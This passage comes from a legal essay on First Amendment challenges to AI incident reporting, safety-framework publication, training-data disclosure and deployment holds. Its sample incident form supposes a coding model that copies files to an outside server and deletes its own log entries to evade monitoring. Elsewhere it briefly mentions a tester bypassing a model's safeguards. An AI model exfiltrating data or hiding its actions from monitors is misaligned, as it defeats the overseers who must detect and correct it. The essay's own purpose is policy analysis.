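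A challenge to a different provision could also weaken the states' defense of incident reporting. All three acts are severable, so a court could strike down the framework requirement, which compels publication, and leave the reporting duty standing. The reporting duty would then lack the conduct rule that justified it. To avoid this, a state would have to persuade the court to remove only the duty to publish a framework and keep the duty to follow one.

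A legislature could avoid most of these difficulties by regulating the dangerous conduct directly. It could forbid developers to run a frontier model without a working way to shut it down, or require them to suspend a model after certain incidents until they had fixed the fault. A report would then show whether a developer had broken the first rule, or trigger the suspension required by the second.

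California may be moving toward mandatory safety standards. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the governor ordered new safety rules in September amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes plans for mandatory standards. If these became law, they would strengthen the case for the reporting duty under FAIR more than any change to the reports themselves.

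### Injuries, drug reactions and tax returns

A state will probably also argue that if incident reports are unconstitutional, so are many ordinary government forms. Federal rules require employers to report a worker's death within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. Drug manufacturers have 15 days to report a serious and unexpected reaction to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Anyone with enough income must file a tax return.

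These duties fit FAIR better than SB 53 does because each serves a substantial rule about conduct. The statute behind the injury reports requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. A company can't sell a new drug without the FDA's approval, which the agency can withdraw if reports show the drug is unsafe. A tax return shows how much the taxpayer must pay.

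How courts have justified these reporting duties is less clear, because the injury and drug rules do not appear to have produced a leading First Amendment decision. The rules' long survival shows that most lawyers assume they are valid, but it doesn't show why. After *Chiles*, a state would also have to rely on one of these duties rather than on all of them together.

The federal rules offer a useful lesson in drafting because both separate reporting an event from admitting responsibility for it. Under a note to the injury rule, reporting an injury does not mean that the employer was at fault or broke any safety rule. Under the FDA's rule, a manufacturer must report reactions whether or not anyone considers them drug-related, but it need not admit that its drug caused them and can leave the argument about causes for later.

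Courts have said more about tax forms. In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), a lawyer had left clients' names off the form that businesses use to report cash payments above $10,000. The Eighth Circuit rejected his First Amendment objection, in part because filling in the form did not make him spread a political or ideological message. In 2011, another court built on that reasoning to uphold a requirement to file information with a securities regulator.

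### Filings that only an agency sees

Full Value Advisors was a hedge fund that bought shares in companies and pressed their executives to change course. Investment managers with at least $100 million in securities must report their holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter, and the Commission normally publishes them. The fund feared that other investors would see what it was buying and drive up the price. It asked the Commission for an exemption and for confidential treatment, but refused to supply the information the Commission needed to judge those requests. When the Commission denied them, the fund argued that even the confidential filing was compelled speech.

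The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in *Full Value Advisors, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011). Judge Janice Rogers Brown distinguished the filing from the flag salute in *Barnette* and the motto in *Wooley* because the Commission, "not the public", was the fund's only audience. She saw no attempt to suppress ideas or manipulate public debate. She compared the filing to a tax return and quoted Justice Frank Murphy's concurrence in *Barnette*, which accepted that the "essential operations of government" may sometimes require disclosure, as when a court compels testimony. She concluded that the filing was a rational means of deciding who deserved confidentiality. The Supreme Court declined to hear the fund's appeal that June (Stride 2011, *Fund's Disclosure Fight Falls Short In Supreme Court*).

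Brown's free speech analysis does not mention FAIR, which makes it especially useful to a state. The state can invoke *Full Value* without identifying any conduct that the reports it requires accompany. It would argue that a government has to know about dangerous events to deal with them, and that a confidential form interferes very little with anyone's freedom to speak.

But the decision has limits. The Commission needed the information to decide whether to grant the fund's requests, whereas a developer reports an incident without having requested anything. The court also relied on the special treatment that securities regulation has long received. And it declined to rule on publication, because the Commission might still have granted the requests. If a California official sent an incident report to a federal agency, the state's public-records exemption would not bind that agency, although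 federal law has its own protection for trade secrets.

*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) poses a greater difficulty, because there the Supreme Court struck down a filing requirement even though the filings were also supposed to be confidential. California required charities that raised money in the state to give its Attorney General the names and addresses of their major donors. The state said it needed the lists to detect fraud. Two conservative charities objected that donors would stop giving if they feared exposure, and they had evidence of threats against people associated with them. They also had good reason to doubt the promise of confidentiality, since the state had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the donor forms on its website.

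Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a 6–3 majority, held that a disclosure demand can discourage people from associating even if the general public never sees the answers. The six justices agreed that California's rule failed at least "exacting" scrutiny, which requires a demand to be substantially related to an important interest and narrowly tailored to it. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year, yet the state could hardly show that it had ever used the donor lists to start an investigation. It could instead send a subpoena or an audit letter to a charity it suspected.

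After that decision, the sentence in *Full Value* about the audience is not enough by itself to defend a state's reporting requirement. Confidentiality reduces the burden on a speaker, but the First Amendment still applies. The Ninth Circuit reached the same conclusion in 2024 about the reports on risks to children.

*Americans for Prosperity* nonetheless differs from a case about AI incident reports. It protected the right to join and support a group anonymously, and a developer that reports stolen weights doesn't expose its supporters. Roberts also said that tax collection might raise different issues. The two decisions are compatible if courts treat confidentiality as one reason for leniency and then ask whom the disclosure is likely to deter, and from what.

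Incident reports would also do fairly well under exacting scrutiny. California demanded donor lists from tens of thousands of charities in case one of them was dishonest, whereas it demands incident reports from only a handful of companies, and only after something has gone badly wrong. The narrow definition of an incident, which excluded the OpenAI hack, is an advantage here. A subpoena is a poor substitute because the state can't issue one about an incident it doesn't know about.

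The quarterly summaries of internal risk are more exposed to a compelled-speech challenge. They are due on a schedule, like the donor lists, and they describe a developer's opinions about danger. The state can reply that it requires only a summary of assessments the developer has already made, so the opinion exists before the state compels its disclosure. That reply is weaker if the developer made the assessment because the law required its framework to provide for one.

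### A sample form, field by field

Suppose a developer's own engineers use a model to write code. One night the model copies files to an outside server, then deletes entries from its activity log to avoid detection by the monitoring software. An agency asks for five things on its form, and the developer answers as follows.

| Field | Answer |
|---|---|
| Time | Began at 02:10 on 3 March; staff found it at 09:40 on 5 March |
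| System affected | Version 4.1 of the coding model, running on an internal cluster |
| Harm | 40 files copied; nobody hurt |
| Suspected cause | The model had probably learned in training that the monitor got in the way of its tasks |
| Adequacy of safeguards | The monitoring was inadequate for a model this capable |

The time is a plain fact, like the hour of a recruiting interview. To work out its deadline in New York or Illinois, the developer must judge when a gap in the log gave it grounds for a reasonable belief. But that judgement is about when to act, and the form doesn't require the developer to state it.

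The name of the system is also a fact rather than an opinion, even though it is sensitive. A description of an internal cluster could help an attacker, which is a reason to keep the report confidential and leave out unnecessary detail.

Limited harm can be reported as a count, such as the number of files taken or people sent to hospital, but widespread damage has to be estimated. The definition of catastrophic risk includes property losses above $1 billion to which the model "materially" contributed, so somebody has to value the losses and divide the responsibility between the model and other causes. Accountants and insurers make similar judgements every day, and few of them are politically controversial, but two honest companies could reach different figures.

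A developer's answer about what caused an incident is a hypothesis. Engineers may need months to learn why a model behaved as it did, but two states give developers 72 hours to file. A form that required an explanation would compel the developer to state a scientific opinion it might not hold. The agency could accept "unknown" as an answer, or request any analysis the developer had already completed. All three states let developers amend a report later, which makes an early guess less risky.

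None of the three statutes requires the developer to identify a cause or evaluate its safeguards, so in that respect they mostly require facts. But they do require the developer to explain why the incident qualifies, which is unusually hard in this example. Since nobody was hurt, the event counts only if the model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer has to take a position on a subject about which experts disagree, on a form that otherwise resembles an accident report. A state could reduce the problem by listing observable triggers, such as a model deleting its own logs or copying its own weights, and letting the agency assess the risk. New York also has to be careful about adding reporting requirements, because the RAISE Act lets its office consider more of them, including information about what follows an incident.

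The last field most clearly compels opinion, because safeguards can be judged adequate only against a standard, and SB 53 doesn't set one. The developer would have to choose a standard and judge its own safeguards by it. If the law required developers to keep logs that a model can't edit, the form could require the developer to report whether the model was able to edit its log. The answer would be a fact, and the report would support a rule about conduct.

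## Published safety documents and the commercial speech tests

A developer writing a safety framework must make and publish many of the judgements that the states' incident forms leave out. Under SB 53 the framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does about the danger, and how it protects model weights from theft. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

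A separate transparency report accompanies each new frontier model. Some of it is routine product information, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

California can defend these duties as incidental to regulating conduct. If that fails, the state can concede that the duties compel speech and argue for a lenient test.

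### The framework as a workplace policy

The argument from FAIR starts with a developer's duty to follow its own safety framework or risk a penalty. Suppose the framework says that staff may not release a model until engineers have tested whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. Employees can hardly follow that instruction reliably unless the company writes it down. Federal workplace rules likewise require employers that use hazardous chemicals to keep a written programme on labelling them and training staff, which few people would call compelled speech. After the Seattle ruling, a written policy can be incidental to regulated conduct even if writing it takes judgement.

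The comparison works for the duties to write and follow a framework, but much less well for the duty to publish it. Couriers in Seattle need to see the deactivation policy to keep their accounts, whereas the people who have to follow a safety framework are the developer's own staff, who could read it on an internal site. California could reply that publication helps enforcement, because former employees, journalists and rival companies can notice when a developer breaks a promise they have read. But a copy filed with the Attorney General would serve much of that purpose. The act's full title, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also makes it awkward to argue that informing the public is a by-product.

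Even the duty to comply is open to challenge, because SB 53 sets no minimum for what a developer must promise on each topic. A framework that promised light testing and few precautions would probably satisfy the act if it described them honestly. The act then forbids only departures from the developer's own words, and after *Chiles* a developer can argue that this is not a separate rule about conduct. That argument goes a little too far, since the law routinely holds companies to their own words, in contracts for example. But companies choose to sign contracts, while SB 53 requires the developer to write the promises it is then held to.

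A court that took these points seriously could rely on FAIR to uphold the duties to write and follow a framework, but still want another justification for the duty to publish it. California would most likely answer that the published framework is commercial speech.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The main test of that answer for AI companies is *xAI v. Bonta*, which concerns a different California statute, AB 2013. The statute has required developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. The summary must cover the data's general sources and approximate size, and whether the data includes copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic (artificially generated) data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued just before the law took effect.

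Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026, the same day the Ninth Circuit ruled for Seattle. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that he started from Ninth Circuit precedent that applies strict scrutiny to a duty to disclose information directly to the public, unless the speech is commercial. He concluded that the summaries probably are commercial speech, because they give people information relevant to comparing models on the market.

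That left the two tests for commercial speech. Bernal seemed inclined to regard the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, which would normally mean applying *Zauderer*. But the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, and he thought AB 2013 was "even further afield" from that setting, so he applied *Central Hudson*. He found it too early to tell whether the law required more disclosure than necessary and denied xAI an injunction, but he warned that the company had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

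The choice of test matters most when a law requires more detail than its purpose needs. Courts applying *Zauderer* are fairly tolerant of extra detail, but under *Central Hudson* a judge can ask what each required disclosure adds. For example, someone choosing a chatbot may well care whether its developer trained it on personal information, but it is less obvious why that person needs to know the approximate size of the datasets.

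### The arguments on appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. A brief by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports California together with 28 scholars and civil society groups, sets out the company's arguments in order to answer them. xAI says that commercial speech is only speech that does no more than propose a transaction, and a dataset summary proposes nothing. It adds that it has no economic motive to publish one. The nonprofit replies that the Supreme Court said commercial speech is "usually" defined that way, and that xAI left the word out when it quoted the sentence.

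The reply about motive is stronger. Tobacco sellers have no economic reason to publish health warnings either. If a company's reluctance were enough to make speech fully protected, any business could get that protection for a label it didn't want to print.

The two sides also disagree about *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit held that an Oregon law that requires drug manufacturers to report on their prices regulates commercial speech. xAI argues that the law is different because the reports go to an agency, whereas AB 2013 requires a public posting. But Oregon's agency publishes what it receives, apart from trade secrets, so the difference is small.

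xAI argues that the *Zauderer* test covers only misleading advertising. The nonprofit's opposing position is stronger in the Ninth Circuit, which rejected xAI's argument in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), a case about mobile phone warnings. The appeal may settle less about controversial disclosures because, according to the nonprofit, xAI has dropped its claim that the summaries are controversial or not factual.

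xAI does have a fair point about two items on the list. A developer must explain how its datasets further the system's intended purpose, and what it meant to achieve by cleaning them. The nonprofit sees no controversy in either. That is true of removing duplicates, but a developer may also filter out racist or sexual text to change how its model talks. Explaining that decision comes close to explaining an editorial one, and *Moody* gives such explanations more protection than a list of ingredients would get.

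California told the court that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in giving the public transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) summarises the view of the law's supporters that disclosure is the "lightest touch" available to a government that wants to regulate AI. Under the First Amendment, however, a more restrictive rule can be easier to defend. An order to test a model before release restricts a developer far more than an order to publish a summary, but it regulates conduct rather than speech.

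FAIR appears to have played no part in the case. The nonprofit's brief cites 34 cases but not FAIR, and California would gain little by raising it, since AB 2013 does not regulate which data developers may use. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November.

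### Policies, and opinions about policies

In the appeal, xAI compares AB 2013 to the California law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). That law required social media companies to report how they moderated categories of content including hate speech, racism, misinformation and radicalisation. The district court applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. It held that the reports were not commercial speech and blocked the requirement under strict scrutiny.

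The court said that a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies may be commercial speech, but it distinguished them from the platform's "opinions about and reasons for those policies." To fill in the report, a company had to restate its practices in the state's terms, which revealed whether it thought a category such as misinformation deserved special treatment.

AB 2013 mostly stays on the safe side of that line. SB 53 is harder to place. The framework it requires is itself a policy, which the developer writes in its own words and with its own thresholds. But a developer that makes a material change must also publish its justification, which is a reason for a policy, the kind of speech *X Corp.* protected. For example, a developer that relaxes its rule on biological risks because it now thinks it overestimated them has to explain this in public. California would emphasise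 that the subject is laboratory technique, not racism, and that discussing it involves no censorship. That difference is real, but a court could treat it as bearing on how controversial the speech is and still decline to call the speech commercial.

The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer must state its view and may face a penalty for how it states it. An exception for reasonable statements made in good faith removes much of this danger, but a cautious lawyer would still edit the document heavily.

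### The climate cases

The most recent ruling on such judgements is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on 9 November 2026 and which concerns California's two climate disclosure laws. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, also wrote the emissions law, SB 253, which applies to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. The climate-risk law, SB 261, applies to those with more than $500 million and requires a report every two years. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports the opinion's estimates that the laws cover 1,971 and 2,675 companies respectively.

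King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261* (2026) recounts that at the January hearing, Judge Jacqueline Nguyen asked whether California was defending the laws as incidental to regulating conduct, and noted that the state already regulates emissions. Emissions reports could help the state enforce limits on emissions, but neither disclosure law sets such a limit, and the court based its decision on commercial speech instead.

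FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* describes a disagreement over which transaction counts when the state compels commercial speech. The Chamber argued that such speech usually belongs at the point of sale or in marketing, while the state argued that the relevant transaction is investment. The Chamber also worried that if investors' interest in a subject were enough, a government could make companies publish their thoughts on almost anything.

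Nguyen, writing for the majority, accepted the state's theory for emissions from a company's own operations and purchased energy. She wrote that these disclosures "function like product warnings in capital markets". They were factual and did not require any company to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. She applied intermediate review without deciding whether *Zauderer* would have been enough. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) notes that the court credited studies finding that mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 per cent.

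That part of the ruling is unfavorable to xAI, whose appeal the court heard nine days later. It shows that information on a company's website can be commercial speech even if it doesn't advertise anything, and that a court need not choose between *Zauderer* and *Central Hudson* if the state has enough evidence to pass *Central Hudson*, the harder test.

SB 261 failed, even though companies could write the risk reports in their own words. California argued that a company can disclose a risk without endorsing a policy, but the majority thought the law compelled "subjective ideological assessments". As Morrison Foerster explains, a company had to predict future legislation, litigation and damage to its reputation, and to say how climate change should influence its strategy. The court applied strict scrutiny and found that California had less restrictive options, such as rewarding voluntary disclosure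 or regulating emissions directly.

The duty to report suppliers' and customers' emissions failed for a different reason. Those emissions depend on what other people do, so statements about them were too loosely connected to the company's own operations and dealings with investors to count as commercial speech.

Judge Mark Bennett, who dissented in the Seattle case, disagreed with part of the decision. The ruling concerns only a preliminary injunction, and the district court must still decide whether the emissions rules can survive without the part about suppliers and customers.

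### What makes a disclosure controversial

The word "uncontroversial" in the *Zauderer* test has mattered since *NIFLA*, the pregnancy-centre case. The Supreme Court refused to apply the test there because the notice described free or low-cost services offered by the state, not the centres' own, and because those services included abortion, a controversial subject. The Court added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products, but it did not say how to recognise them.

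Lower courts have since disagreed about what kind of controversy counts. In the Berkeley case, shops had to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal guidelines on radiation. Scientists disagreed about the danger, but the Ninth Circuit upheld the warning because it did not make shops take sides in "a heated political controversy". Later panels rejected warnings about glyphosate and acrylamide even though there was no comparable political fight over them.

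Facts about a dataset pass the test on either view. Whether the data includes personal information is a factual question, and the developer is best placed to answer it. Political disputes over copyright or privacy do not make the answer itself controversial.

A statement about catastrophic risk is different, because nobody can look up the chance that a model will help to kill more than 50 people. Under the glyphosate ruling, scientific disagreement about that chance would be enough to make the statement controversial. People also disagree politically about whether such risks deserve so much attention. A statute requiring every developer to warn customers that advanced AI may cause a catastrophe would force some of them to express the other side's position, much as the pregnancy centres had to.

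SB 53 lets a developer write that it considers the risk from its models negligible. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology makes a similar point about AB 2013, under which xAI writes the summaries and can add any context it likes. Before November, this freedom would have given the state a fairly strong defense. After *Sanchez* it is not enough, because companies also chose their own words under SB 261.

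California's best argument for distinguishing SB 261 is that the climate reports covered how politics and the weather might affect a business, whereas a safety document describes what the developer's own product can do. Manufacturers have long had to warn people about dangerous products, and *NIFLA* did not disturb those requirements. Nguyen compared an emissions figure to a product warning, and a summary of tests on a model is surely closer to one.

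A developer has two replies, and I find neither decisive.

 

One objection to treating published safety documents as commercial speech is that catastrophic risk often depends on other people. A model helps to make a weapon only if somebody asks it to, and *Sanchez* denied commercial status to reports about the conduct of suppliers and customers. But ordinary products often carry warnings about misuse, and a developer can test how its model responds to a dangerous request without studying any particular customer.

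The other reply is that buyers may not care about the information. Bernal treated dataset summaries as commercial partly because they help people compare models. But the victims of a catastrophe would mostly be bystanders, and a buyer may not care whether a model could help a stranger attack a power grid. Investors might care, since a disaster could ruin the developer, but relying on their interest raises the Chamber's worry again that the theory has no stopping point.

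Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that the recent cases follow a pattern, though not a formal rule. Judges seem more cautious about disclosures that suggest a product is harmful or undercut a company's own message than about those that simply explain how the product works. A risk summary can fall into both categories. But developers do publish such material. The nonprofit's brief cites model documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a risk framework that xAI dated 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. A company will find it hard to argue that a subject is foreign to its commercial message when it has its own web page on that subject, although SB 53 takes away its freedom to delete the page.

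SB 53's publication duties would therefore probably not all receive the same review.

| What the developer must publish | Closest ruling | Likely review |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages and intended uses | Bernal on AB 2013 | *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* |
| How it protects model weights | *X Corp.* on existing policies | Probably *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* |
| Its thresholds for dangerous abilities | *X Corp.* on existing policies; *Sanchez* on SB 261 | Uncertain |
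| Its justification for changing the framework | *X Corp.* on reasons for policies | Serious risk of strict scrutiny |
| Summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments | *Sanchez* on SB 261 | Serious risk of strict scrutiny |

The last two could survive strict scrutiny. Preventing mass deaths is as compelling an interest as a state can have, but California would have more trouble showing that less restrictive alternatives are inadequate. A developer could argue that the state should rely on voluntary frameworks, accept confidential filings or set safety standards directly. The state has a good answer on voluntary frameworks, because a company can abandon them when they become inconvenient. Its answer on confidential filings is weaker, because it already accepts them for incidents and for summaries of internal risk.

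### Drafting for a lower level of review

The largest change a legislature could make is to add a minimum standard. If California enacted the mandatory standards that Governor Newsom has proposed, developers would use their frameworks to explain how they intended to meet them. The duties to write and follow a framework would then fit FAIR about as well as Seattle's deactivation policies do, but the duty to publish it would still need a separate defence.

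That defence is stronger if the statute separates the steps. One section could require a developer to adopt a framework and follow it, and another could require the developer to post it. The second section would then compel disclosure of an existing policy, which *X Corp.* suggested a state may do. A court might reject this distinction, because the same statute would have required the developer to create the policy. But the first section would still regulate conduct, and judges could assess the second separately.

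Asking for facts instead of judgements would help here, as it does with evaluations. A transparency report could list test results, and a developer that changes its framework could publish a marked-up copy instead of a justification. Developers would no longer have to give an explanation, which is sometimes the most useful part for readers, though most would probably offer one anyway.

The two defences call for different statements of purpose. To rely on FAIR, a state should say that it wants to control what developers do with dangerous models, whereas to have a disclosure treated as commercial speech, it should say that buyers and investors need the information. A single declaration that the public deserves transparency does little for either argument, so each section of the statute should have its own findings.

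Those findings should rest on evidence. In *Sanchez*, California had studies showing that emissions reports reduce emissions, and it won on that point. It lost on its other claim, that companies were misleading the public about their climate records, because the evidence did not show that they did so routinely. Comparable data on catastrophes is unlikely to exist because they are rare, but a legislature could collect evidence on whether developers that publish a framework test their models more thoroughly, or whether business customers consult it before they buy.

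Finally, the requirements most vulnerable to legal challenge should be easy to remove, which may not be true of Wiener's emissions law. SB 53 is severable, and its transparency report already lists basic product facts separately from the risk summaries, so a court could strike the summaries and leave the rest of the report in force.

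## Deployment holds

An order not to release a model compels almost no speech, so Chief Justice Roberts's reasoning about incidental speech has little bearing here. The developer's main objection is that releasing a model is a kind of publication and the government has blocked it. The dispute is over whether release is conduct, like opening a restaurant, or speech, like printing a book.

The federal government has already imposed one hold. On the evening of 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. The government's side said a tester had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could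 help make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

More holds may follow. Besides the three bills in Congress, a September draft would have let the federal government block models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that in November, four advocacy groups asked a San Francisco court to stop five AI companies from developing or deploying new models. Although the groups are private, the First Amendment would apply to any injunction they won, because a court is part of the government.

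### Services, weights and internal use

A hold can stop a developer from offering a hosted service, publishing a model's weights or using the model internally, and the speech claim differs for each.

Most leading American developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. Customers send prompts and receive answers without seeing the weights, architecture or source code, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. If a hold on such a service restricts speech, that speech must be in the answers, most of which are generated only when a customer asks for them.

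Publishing weights looks much more like ordinary publication, because the developer posts a file that anyone can download and run. The government also has a stronger reason to prevent it. A company can switch off a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did, but it can't recall a file from everyone who has copied it, and people who run their own copy can remove its safeguards.

A developer that uses a model only internally has the weakest claim to be publishing anything, because it has no outside audience. Its researchers could still object that a hold interferes with their research, but the hold only takes away a tool and leaves them free to publish their findings.

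### The case for conduct

A government defending a hold would argue that the hold regulates the offering of a product. While it lasts, the developer may describe the model, publish its test scores and criticise the officials. The law schools in FAIR were likewise free to criticise the recruiters they had to admit.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written while SB 1047 was before the California legislature, makes the fullest version of this argument. A training process produces a model's weights, so nobody writes them, and nobody can simply read them. The essay argues that the model's answers are not the developer's expression either, because developers build these models to say almost anything. ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing, and it can call Paul the best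 Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagrees. The essay concludes that a model is a tool for expression, which the government has more freedom to regulate than expression itself. It compares a hold to a ban on outdoor burning in a dry year, an example close to the one Justice Gorsuch later used in *Chiles*.

The essay argues partly that weights don't qualify as expression because they are not meant to convey a "particularized message", but the Supreme Court has relaxed that test. *Hurley* protected a parade with no single message, and a bookshop doesn't lose its rights by stocking books its owner has never read. The state would do better to stress that a bookshop chooses among works that people wrote, whereas nobody at OpenAI wrote or chose the answer about rootworms. Justice Barrett's question in *Moody*, whether a human being has made an expressive choice, supports this distinction.

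The state can also cite *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), one of several software cases that Mark and Scher collect. The defendants sold a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, and urged them to follow every signal without second-guessing it. The Second Circuit held that signals used in this way were not protected speech, even though they were English words, because they worked like commands to a machine. The sellers therefore had to register with the regulator. This reasoning applies in much the same way to an AI agent that breaks into a network by sending it commands, but not to a chatbot that explains a security flaw to a student, because the student thinks about the explanation before acting on it.

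### Code and weights as speech

Developers' best precedents come from 1990s disputes over federal export rules that required a licence to publish some encryption software abroad or online. EFF, a digital-rights group that fought those rules, used the slogan "code is speech" in June 2026 to argue that restrictions on AI models raise the same concerns.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel agreed that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas and held that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. But the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules, so the opinion is not binding precedent.

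Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate. The court added that judges weighing the government's reasons for restricting a program should consider what the program can do.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a computer program was speech but still upheld an order to take it down. A hacker magazine had posted the program, which unlocked the copy protection on DVDs, and film studios had obtained the order. The court applied intermediate review, reasoning that Congress had targeted the program's ability to unlock discs, not the information it conveyed to other programmers. A deployment hold based on what a model can do would fit *Corley* well,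 so a developer could lose even if the court agreed that code is speech.

Weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly give instructions to machines. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. They read *Bernstein* as denying protection to object code, but the panel left that question open. They think the First Amendment probably does protect the algorithms used to train and run a model, because engineers write and discuss those algorithms. A hold that covers the weights but leaves the developer free to publish its methods is therefore easier to defend.

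Weights may count as speech even though people can't read them. Nobody can read a film file either, yet a ban on distributing one would plainly restrict speech, because a machine turns the file into a film. A developer can argue that a machine likewise turns weights into prose. But a film file produces the same film every time, and people made that film. Another Lawfare essay argues that language models are "pure speech" that should receive strict scrutiny, but concedes that the point is contestable. In October 2026, Vagle still considered it unclear whether weights are speech (*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, 2026).

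### Users' right to the answers

In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that a model's output is speech rather than conduct, and that treating it as conduct would let the government decide which answers a model may give. Barthold works for TechFreedom, a technology policy group whose *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) bases that protection on the right to editorial control and the right to information.

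The right to receive information is more promising for a developer facing a hold, because a court can recognise it without deciding who the speaker is. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law requiring the Post Office to hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the addressees' rights, so it did not need to decide whether the foreign publishers had any.

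Federal judge Anne Conway used similar reasoning in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024, which she blamed on his conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her lawsuit, as it had barred similar claims over other media. Conway refused to dismiss the case in May 2025. According to Courthouse News, she wrote that the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", and that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech.

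Conway's decision was narrower than a ruling that chatbot output is not speech, which is how some reports read it. The Free Speech Center reports that she limited her conclusion to "this stage" of the case. She also held that the company could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's "speech".

AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the result unfortunate, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free speech group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis cursory. No higher court reviewed the ruling. A defendant usually can't appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and this case ended before a final judgment. In January 2026 Character Technologies and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the lawsuit, giving the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree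 to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). Legal Newsline reports that by 13 January the lawyers for Garcia and other families had settled all their claims in principle.

*Garcia* is weak support for either side in a dispute over a hold, because it is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge and concerned damages for a past injury, not a ban on release. But a developer could still cite its holding on users' rights, even if a court decides that the developer itself is not speaking.

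Customers can also sue. On 23 June, the legal-technology company Legion LegalTech asked a federal court in Washington to set aside the order against Anthropic, according to The Next Web (2026). In its complaint, Legion called Fable and its answers "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from some economic sanctions, according to Harvard Law Review. But Commerce had acted under a different statute, and it lifted the order a week later.

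A customer's claim is fairly modest when the hold covers one model, because the customer can ask another model the same question. The claim would be much stronger against an order like the one the advocacy groups want, which would block every new model from five companies.

### A model trained on a written constitution

Anthropic has a further argument that many software companies lack. It trains its Claude models on a long document about values and character, which it calls a constitution. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic sued. In March, Özden, then a third-year law student at Cornell, proposed in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* that the company could also rely on *303 Creative*.

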